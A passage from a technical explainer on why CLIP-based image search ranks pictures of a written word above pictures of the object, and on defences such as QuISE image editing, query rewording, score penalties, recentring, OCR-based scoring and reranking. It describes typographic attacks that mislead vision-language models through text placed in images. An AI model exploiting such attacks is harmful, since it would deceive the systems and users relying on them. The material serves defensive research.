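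Switching off heads can't leave the reading of useful words intact, either. In *Label-Free Localization*, scrambled letters identified almost the same heads as real words did in the smaller of two models, and largely the same heads in the larger one. Those heads evidently respond to how writing looks, whatever it spells. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method must reduce legitimate reading, but they leave measuring the loss to future work.

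Whether making the model read less is worthwhile depends on what people search for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 of every 1,000 searches in a shop depend on reading a label, and that 60 of these that used to succeed fail once the model can't read. If matching the search to words written in the picture spoils 2% of the other 700 searches, the change fixes only 14. A picture library whose users nearly always want the thing, not the word, could get better results overall.

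Cao and colleagues reply that recognising objects and reading text are different problems, and suggest leaving reading to a separate OCR model. An engine could also keep two embeddings for each picture, one from the original CLIP and one from a version that reads less. At four bytes per number, a second embedding of 512 numbers takes only about 2 kilobytes, or 16 gigabytes for a catalogue of 8 million products. The second embedding is unnecessary with Defense-Prefix or the "forget to spell" matrix, because one stored embedding can serve both purposes.

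The reply answers the objection about lost ability, but the engine still has to choose which embedding to use. For the query "apple", the right choice depends on whether the user wants fruit or products with the name on them. If the engine chooses wrongly, having a second embedding doesn't help. Taking the higher of the two scores wouldn't work, because the original CLIP would still score the word-only images highly.

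### Replacing only the words that affect the answer

A method that suppressed misleading words and kept useful ones would avoid this choice. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, August 2026) attempts this for vision-language models that answer questions about pictures. It changes the picture, not the model, so it also works with closed models.

Suppose the picture shows a clock beside a note reading "taxi", and the question is what object it shows. QuISE proceeds in four steps:

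1. The model reads the text in the picture, and OCR software locates it.
2. The model selects any text that might influence its answer, in this case "taxi".
3. QuISE makes two edited pictures, replacing "taxi" with a different word in each. Both words must be irrelevant to the question and to the rest of the picture.
4. The model answers the question for both edited pictures. If the answers agree, QuISE uses that answer. If they don't, it keeps the answer for the original picture.

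The last step is for questions that require reading. If somebody asks what the note says, the two edited pictures should give different answers, so the method keeps the original answer.

Across three sets of attacks, QuISE raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 46.8% to 78.0% and changed only 0.8% of the model's correct answers to wrong ones. On questions about text in unaltered pictures, the model kept about 80% of its original score, compared with 40% when Lu and colleagues used a single edited picture and skipped the agreement check. They tested question answering, not retrieval. Both of Liu and colleagues' papers report results for classification and question answering, and a 2026 defence with text-to-image retrieval scores is hard to find.

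QuISE's test of relevance stops being useful when the misleading text is the query itself. In the clock example, the question doesn't contain the word "taxi", and it can be answered from the clock once the word is gone. In a search for "violin", the word "violin" is fully relevant to the query whether it appears on a shoe, on a photograph of a violin or on the hand-lettered sign that the designer wants. A rule that replaced all text relevant to the query would remove the word from all three, which would suit the teacher but hide the sign from the designer.

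The agreement check doesn't prevent the sign's score from dropping. A search engine would compare similarity scores rather than answers, and replacing "violin" with either of two irrelevant words would lower the sign's score by a similar amount. The scores of the two edited pictures would therefore agree, and the engine would accept the lower score. The same would happen with the shoe.

Lu and colleagues' own experiments suggest a better way to tell the shoe from the labelled violin. They compared text relevant to the question and supported by the picture with text that was relevant but unsupported. The two models they tested were 10 to 12 percentage points more accurate with the supported text. An engine could likewise paint out "violin" and check whether the rest of the picture still shows one. The labelled violin would pass, but so would any photograph that CLIP recognises without its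 label. The shoe and the designer's sign would both fail.

The editing also depends on the query, so a search engine couldn't do it while building its index. It would have to edit pictures after somebody typed "violin", which is practical for a few dozen results but not for a gallery of millions.

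## Changing the search system around the model

An engineer can leave CLIP unmodified and still change the query, the scoring rule and the pictures that enter the gallery. Changing the query takes the least work, because the stored image vectors stay as they are.

### Rewording the query

CLIP learned from captions, and a one-word query doesn't look much like a caption. In *Designing Interfaces for Multimodal Vector Search Applications*, a 2024 paper from the search company Marqo, Elliott, Hamer and Clark therefore suggest placing short queries inside a longer template. When the user types "violin", the engine searches for "a photo of a violin", or for a black-and-white image of one if the user has picked that style from a menu.

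A template such as "a photo of a violin" might lower the ranking of a word on a blank background. But the shoe labelled "violin" is also a photograph, so the template gives no reason to rank it lower, and the query still contains the word on the label. Azuma and Matsui used this kind of wording in their classification tests, and unmodified CLIP correctly classified fewer than half of the objects with real misleading labels. Templates can also backfire. When Qin and colleagues put "scene text" in front of a word, CLIP became worse at finding that word in street scenes.

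### Subtracting an unwanted term

Elliott and colleagues also describe a search page with separate boxes for "more of this" and "less of this". The engine encodes each entry on its own, multiplies it by a weight and adds the results. For a Scandinavian dining chair without upholstery, the query vector is

$$\mathbf{q}=N\big[\,1.0\,\mathbf{t}_{\text{dining chair}}+0.6\,\mathbf{t}_{\text{scandinavian design}}-1.1\,\mathbf{t}_{\text{upholstery}}\big]$$

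where $N$ scales the vector to length one. They suggest that marketplaces subtract a phrase about low quality and JPEG artefacts in the same way, to push poor photographs down the results. They illustrate this with search results but report no measurements.

They don't try subtracting a term for writing, but the formula shows what that would do. With a weight $\lambda$ on the unwanted term $\mathbf{n}$, the engine ranks images by $\mathbf{t}\cdot\mathbf{v}-\lambda\,\mathbf{n}\cdot\mathbf{v}$, because the scaling is the same for every image and doesn't change their order. The scores below are invented.

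| Image | "violin" | "written text" | Result with $\lambda=0.4$ | Result with $\lambda=1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violin | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.202 | 0.083 |
| Violin labelled "violin" | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.208 | 0.047 |
| Bare word "violin" | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.190 | 0.015 |
| Cello | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.160 | 0.055 |

A weight of 0.4 is enough to move the bare word below both violins. At 1.1, the weight in Elliott and colleagues' examples, the cello also ranks above the labelled violin. The right weight depends on how strongly CLIP associates the phrase "written text" with lettering in general, which would have to be measured for each model. In a grocery shop's image search, where almost every good result has a label, the subtraction would mostly favour packages photographed from the back.

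### Why typing "no text" may fail

A user might try to get the same effect by typing "violin, no text", but CLIP encodes the whole phrase as one vector, and the word "text" contributes to it. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues, 2026) discusses why this goes wrong. Web captions seldom mention what a picture lacks, and a training batch rarely contains two captions that differ only by a "no". CLIP can get a low loss by responding to the main words and largely ignoring how they fit together, so "no text" could even pull the query towards pictures with writing. When the search engine subtracts a term instead, it does so after encoding, so the result doesn't depend on CLIP handling the negation.

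Sammani and colleagues tested how well CLIP image search handles queries that exclude something. They wrote 900 short queries, such as one for a supermarket with a shopping cart but no cashier, and used them to search 25,000 COCO photographs. They then used Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, to check whether each result matched the scene and left out the unwanted thing. CLIP's first result passed both checks for 44.9% of queries.

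Some of those failures don't come from the "no". On an older benchmark with longer queries, the first result fitted the scene 47.2% of the time, and both fitted the scene and left out the unwanted thing 40.3% of the time. So when CLIP found the right scene, the unwanted thing was missing in about 85% of cases, perhaps often by luck. A search for "violin, no text" could likewise seem to work because few violins have writing on them.

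The researchers also found that CLIP's text encoder does register negation. A simple classifier looking at the encoder's fourth layer could tell captions from their negated versions at least 99% of the time. They used the classifier's direction $\mathbf{d}$, a vector of length one, to adjust the encoder's summary of the query, $\mathbf{h}$, at every layer:

$$\mathbf{h}'=(1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{h}+\alpha\,\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert\,\mathbf{d}$$

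With $\alpha=0.13$, the first result passed both checks for 54.3% of queries. The share of queries with at least one good result in the top five rose from 84.7% to 98.0%. The method needs no new image vectors, so a search engine could apply it only to queries that contain a negation. The test queries excluded objects, attributes and actions, but Sammani and colleagues give no separate result for excluding writing. The direction also represents negation in general, so the encoder must still determine what the "no" applies to.

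### Penalizing images that match everything

Changes to the scoring rule don't depend on what the user types. In the visual word sense competition, Dadas subtracted a penalty from each image's cosine score:

$$p_j=\left(\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i\in C}\cos(\mathbf{t}_i,\mathbf{v}_j)\right)\cdot\frac{n_j}{\max_k n_k}$$

The first factor is image $j$'s average similarity to all the phrases in the dataset, $C$. The second compares $n_j$, the number of candidate sets that contain the image, with the highest such number for any image. In an ordinary search engine every image is a candidate for every query, so the second factor would always be 1.

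Removing the penalty from the complete system lowered accuracy from 77.97% to 76.89% in English, a difference of five phrases out of 463. The drop was larger in Italian (69.50% to 65.25%) and Persian (64.00% to 60.50%). The tests were small text-to-image searches, but the system also used Wikipedia, dictionaries and a trained ranking model, so the penalty might help a plain CLIP engine more or less than it did here. Dadas lists the "blue mood" result among the problems that remained.

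An invented example with 1,000 queries shows why a picture of one word can escape:

| Image | Score for "violin" | Average over all queries | Score after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare word "violin" | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Photograph of a violin | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Picture that resembles most queries | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The penalty removes the third picture from contention. The bare word scores highly for only one query, which raises its average by about 0.00014, so it stays ahead of the violin. The penalty would help if pictures of words scored higher than photographs for queries in general. That is possible, but Dadas doesn't report average scores for the two kinds of image.

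### Recentring and retraining

GR-CLIP, the recalibration method that Li and colleagues developed to close the modality gap, turns out to be closely related to this penalty. It subtracts the average query vector $\bar{\mathbf{t}}$ from each query and the average image vector $\bar{\mathbf{v}}$ from each image. The dot product becomes

$$(\mathbf{t}-\bar{\mathbf{t}})\cdot(\mathbf{v}-\bar{\mathbf{v}})=\mathbf{t}\cdot\mathbf{v}-\bar{\mathbf{t}}\cdot\mathbf{v}-\mathbf{t}\cdot\bar{\mathbf{v}}+\bar{\mathbf{t}}\cdot\bar{\mathbf{v}}$$

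For a given query, the last two terms are the same for every image. The term $\bar{\mathbf{t}}\cdot\mathbf{v}$ is the image's average similarity to the queries, which is what Dadas subtracts. In a gallery of images alone, GR-CLIP therefore has the same weakness with a picture that matches a single word. Unlike Dadas's method, GR-CLIP also divides by the length of $\mathbf{v}-\bar{\mathbf{v}}$. If pictures of words lie unusually far from the average image, this division would lower their scores a little.

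GR-CLIP takes little work to apply. Li and colleagues estimated the averages from about 10,000 queries and 10,000 images, and an engine can subtract them from vectors it has already stored. They needed a separate average for one dataset with very short queries, so a shop would probably have to estimate its own from its search logs.

Sun and colleagues instead retrain the model, with a method called Trident. For each training query they prepare the right document in three forms: a picture, a written description, and the picture with a short summary. With $\mathcal{P}$ as these three versions and $\mathcal{N}$ as the wrong documents, the loss is

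$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{3}\sum_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\log\frac{e^{s_p/\tau}}{\sum_{j\in\mathcal{P}\cup\mathcal{N}}e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

Text and pictures share one denominator in this loss, so a bonus that the model gives to all text changes the loss, whereas in CLIP's own loss it cancels out. This loss is also lowest when the three correct versions score equally, which discourages the model from relying on the written one.

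The table gives average NDCG@10, multiplied by 100, on six collections of charts, slides and other documents. Jina-CLIP-v2 is another dual encoder, and Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B is a retrieval model built on a vision-language model.

| Model | Images only | Text and images mixed |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 48.1 | 9.2 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 with GR-CLIP | 47.9 | 36.0 |
| SigLIP 2 | 40.9 | 3.8 |
| SigLIP 2 with GR-CLIP | 41.5 | 17.1 |
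| Jina-CLIP-v2 | 51.4 | 42.7 |
| Jina-CLIP-v2 with GR-CLIP | 51.2 | 47.8 |
| Jina-CLIP-v2 with Trident | 53.0 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B | 77.6 | 40.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B with Trident | 80.5 | 73.9 |

Both methods help greatly when text documents compete with images. In the image-only column, the one resembling photo search, GR-CLIP barely changes the scores and Trident adds two or three points.

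Neither result involves pictures of a word competing with pictures of the thing. Trident might strengthen the shortcut, because charts and slides are usually relevant for their writing, and the training rewards a model for using that writing. Adding pictures of the query's words to the wrong documents in $\mathcal{N}$ would train the model directly against the shortcut, but Sun and colleagues didn't try this.

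### Rewarding or discounting words that OCR finds

The methods so far leave an image's writing and its visible objects mixed together in one vector. OCR gives the engine separate information about the writing. Tokura and colleagues use it in STARE's scoring rule:

$$s_j=\cos(\mathbf{t},\mathbf{v}_j)+\lambda\rho_j,\qquad \rho_j=\frac{|T\cap O_j|}{\max_k|T\cap O_k|}$$

$T$ is the set of word pieces in the names that a language model finds in the query, and $O_j$ is the set of word pieces that OCR finds in image $j$. The picture with the most matches gets the full bonus $\lambda$, which the system learns in training, and a picture with half as many matches gets half the bonus. If no picture has a match, $\rho_j$ is zero and the ranking depends only on the cosine. Because the rule compares pictures with one another, a picture that matches only one piece of a long name still gets the full bonus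 if no other picture matches more.

The match had to be restricted to names. When Tokura and colleagues gave the bonus for matching any word in the instruction, Recall@10 fell to 87.7% on GoGetIt's new instructions and 89.4% on TextCaps-test, little or no better than with no bonus. Words such as "bring" and "shelf" give little indication of what is printed on the object.

This suggests one way to guess what a user wants. A brand of raisins is a name, so STARE raises the scores of pictures that display it. "Violin" is an ordinary noun, so the system should give no bonus to the shoe or the bare word. But CLIP's cosine similarity already reflects the text in a picture, and withholding a bonus doesn't remove that effect.

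An engine could go further and make the weight negative when the user wants the thing. Tokura and colleagues only reward matches, so the numbers here are invented:

| Image | Cosine | OCR finds "violin" | Word rewarded by 0.10 | Word discounted by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violin | 0.27 | No | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Violin labelled "violin" | 0.30 | Yes | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Bare word "violin" | 0.29 | Yes | 0.39 | 0.24 |
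| Shoe labelled "violin" | 0.25 | Yes | 0.35 | 0.20 |

The designer who collects lettering would use the fourth column and the teacher the fifth. The discount puts the plain violin first for the teacher, but it lowers the labelled violin's score as much as the bare word's, so an unlabelled cello with a cosine of 0.26 would now rank above the labelled violin.

It would be fairer to discount only what the writing adds. The engine could blur the text in a copy of each picture, encode both versions ahead of time and combine their scores:

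$$s_j(\beta)=v_j+\beta\,(s_j-v_j)$$

Here $s_j$ is the original picture's score and $v_j$ is the blurred copy's. When $\beta$ is 0, the writing has no effect on the ranking. A value of 1 gives the ordinary ranking, and values above 1 favour pictures that display the word. With the text blurred, the labelled violin would still score for showing a violin, while the picture of the bare word would be nearly blank. Blurring worked well in Hufe and colleagues' classification tests, but a search test of this combined score is hard to find. The method would also fail without warning on lettering that the OCR software misses, since CLIP may still read it.

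Some photo-search tools already separate searching for what a picture shows from searching for the text in it. Immich, an open-source program for managing a personal photo collection, lists "contextual" search, which uses CLIP, and search for text in images as different options. Google Photos uses quotation marks for a similar purpose. A separate text search gives the designer what she needs, but it doesn't stop the teacher's CLIP search from ranking pictures of a word too high. Complaints about this from Immich users are hard to find, perhaps because the problem is rare in personal photographs or because people scroll past a stray screenshot in their results.

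### Searching written descriptions

*Vision-Free Retrieval* (Ntinou, Xenos et al., 2025) drops the image encoder from the search itself. A vision-language model writes a detailed description of each picture and a structured list of the objects in it. A text encoder then turns the description and the query into vectors, and the engine ranks the pictures by cosine similarity, as before.

This system, LexiCLIP, does well in ordinary text-to-image search. After fine-tuning, its Recall@1 was 79.2% on Flickr30k and 52.7% on COCO, close to the 79.5% and 51.3% of the largest OpenCLIP model in the comparison, which has about eight times as many parameters. It was well ahead on short queries cut from Flickr30k captions, with a mean average precision of 55.1% against 36.5%. That result calls for some caution, because a version of the model that wrote the descriptions was also used to help determine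 which pictures counted as correct answers.

Describing an image took about 0.2 seconds on a powerful graphics processor. At that rate, one processor would need 18 or 19 days to describe a catalogue of 8 million products, though Ntinou and colleagues expect optimized software to be much faster. The descriptions also leave things out. They contained the exact names of only 69% of the object categories that COCO's annotators had marked, although some of the rest may appear under other names.

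Ntinou and colleagues didn't test pictures of words, and a description could easily recreate the shortcut. If it reads "a white shoe with the word violin on the side", the text encoder may match it to the query because it contains "violin". The engine could avoid this with a structured description that puts "shoe" in a list of objects and "violin" in a list of visible words. It could then search only the first list for the teacher and only the second for the designer. This depends on the describing model putting each word in the right list.

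### Asking a second model about the first results

A vision-language model can also rerank the results after the user has typed a query. For each of the first 50 results, the engine could ask the model whether the picture shows a violin and whether it displays the word "violin". The teacher needs pictures that get a yes to the first question, and the designer needs a yes to the second. The labelled violin gets a yes to both, so it stays in the teacher's results.

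Sammani and colleagues used Qwen3-VL in much this way, but to grade search results rather than reorder them. They asked it one question about the scene and another about the unwanted object. Unmodified CLIP's score on the 900 short queries ranged only from 44.9% to 46.9% across three sizes of the grading model. A small model may therefore be good enough, although the three sizes could disagree about individual pictures and still produce similar averages.

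A reranker can only promote pictures that the first search has found. In the invented gallery of 500 violin photographs and 50 word-only images, the top ten contained three or four violin photographs. The top 50 would contain about 30, more than enough to fill the first page. If a gallery held thousands of word-only images, the engine would have to pass many more results to the reranker.

Speed limits how many images the search can pass on. Tokura and colleagues report that STARE took 2.0 seconds per query, compared with 21.3 seconds when GPT-4o did the whole task. Asking a small model a few dozen yes-or-no questions should be faster than that, but still slower than a cosine search alone.

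Text in a picture can mislead the second model too. Without QuISE, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly answered fewer than half of Lu and colleagues' questions about attacked pictures. Asking about the object and the word separately may reduce the confusion, and newer models may be harder to mislead, but a search engine's developers would need to test both possibilities with pictures like the labelled shoe.

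### Rules on uploaded pictures

Large marketplaces already restrict the overlays that could trigger the shortcut. Their stated reasons concern shoppers and picture quality, not embeddings.

Google has the most detailed rules. For a product's main picture, Google's *Image link [image_link]* prohibits text added after the photograph was taken, including prices, calls to buy, words such as "Best", and added brand names or logos. It also prohibits text placeholders such as "Coming soon", so a picture of just a word would break the rules too. It allows writing physically part of the product. A few categories, including software and vehicle parts, may use generic graphics instead of photographs.

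Google disapproves products that break these rules and keeps them off its services. Sellers can correct the picture, request a review in some cases, or turn on an automatic tool. According to Google's *Allow Merchant Center to improve your product images*, the tool tries to erase any text, watermark or logo it detects and replaces the original picture if it succeeds. It is off by default and may fail when heavy text covers the product or the watermark is dense. This is a working, commercial version of painting the words out, though Google offers it as a way to get products approved.

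Amazon also tells sellers not to put text or logos over the product or in the background of a listing's main picture. Its *Image issues* page warns that a listing may disappear from search until the seller supplies a new picture. The text restriction on that page applies only to the main picture, so a search engine that also indexed a listing's other pictures could still encounter overlaid words. eBay's *Picture policy*, as published on its Malaysian site, prohibits added text, artwork, marketing and watermarks in photos generally. eBay can remove a listing, issue a warning or suspend the account.

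Enforcement seems uneven, although the evidence is anecdotal. Amazon seller Seller_FkcLUqQgvJqO4 complains in the forum post *Main Image Policy Violations Increasing* that main pictures with large promotional slogans stay online and that Amazon's reporting tool automatically rejects reports about them. Another seller, Seller_RSaktJ3KqN82w, writes in *Main Product Image Issues* that Amazon kept rejecting pictures of a product that had text on it but accepted an otherwise identical picture without the text. ChannelX (2018), a trade publication, found many Black Friday listings on eBay that broke the picture rules, but that was eight years ago.

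Even if perfectly enforced, rules against overlaid text would still allow a seller to print "violin" on an actual shoe, because nothing has been added to the photograph. The rules also wouldn't suit a stock-photo library or an archive, where posters, signs and hand-lettered words are among the things people search for.
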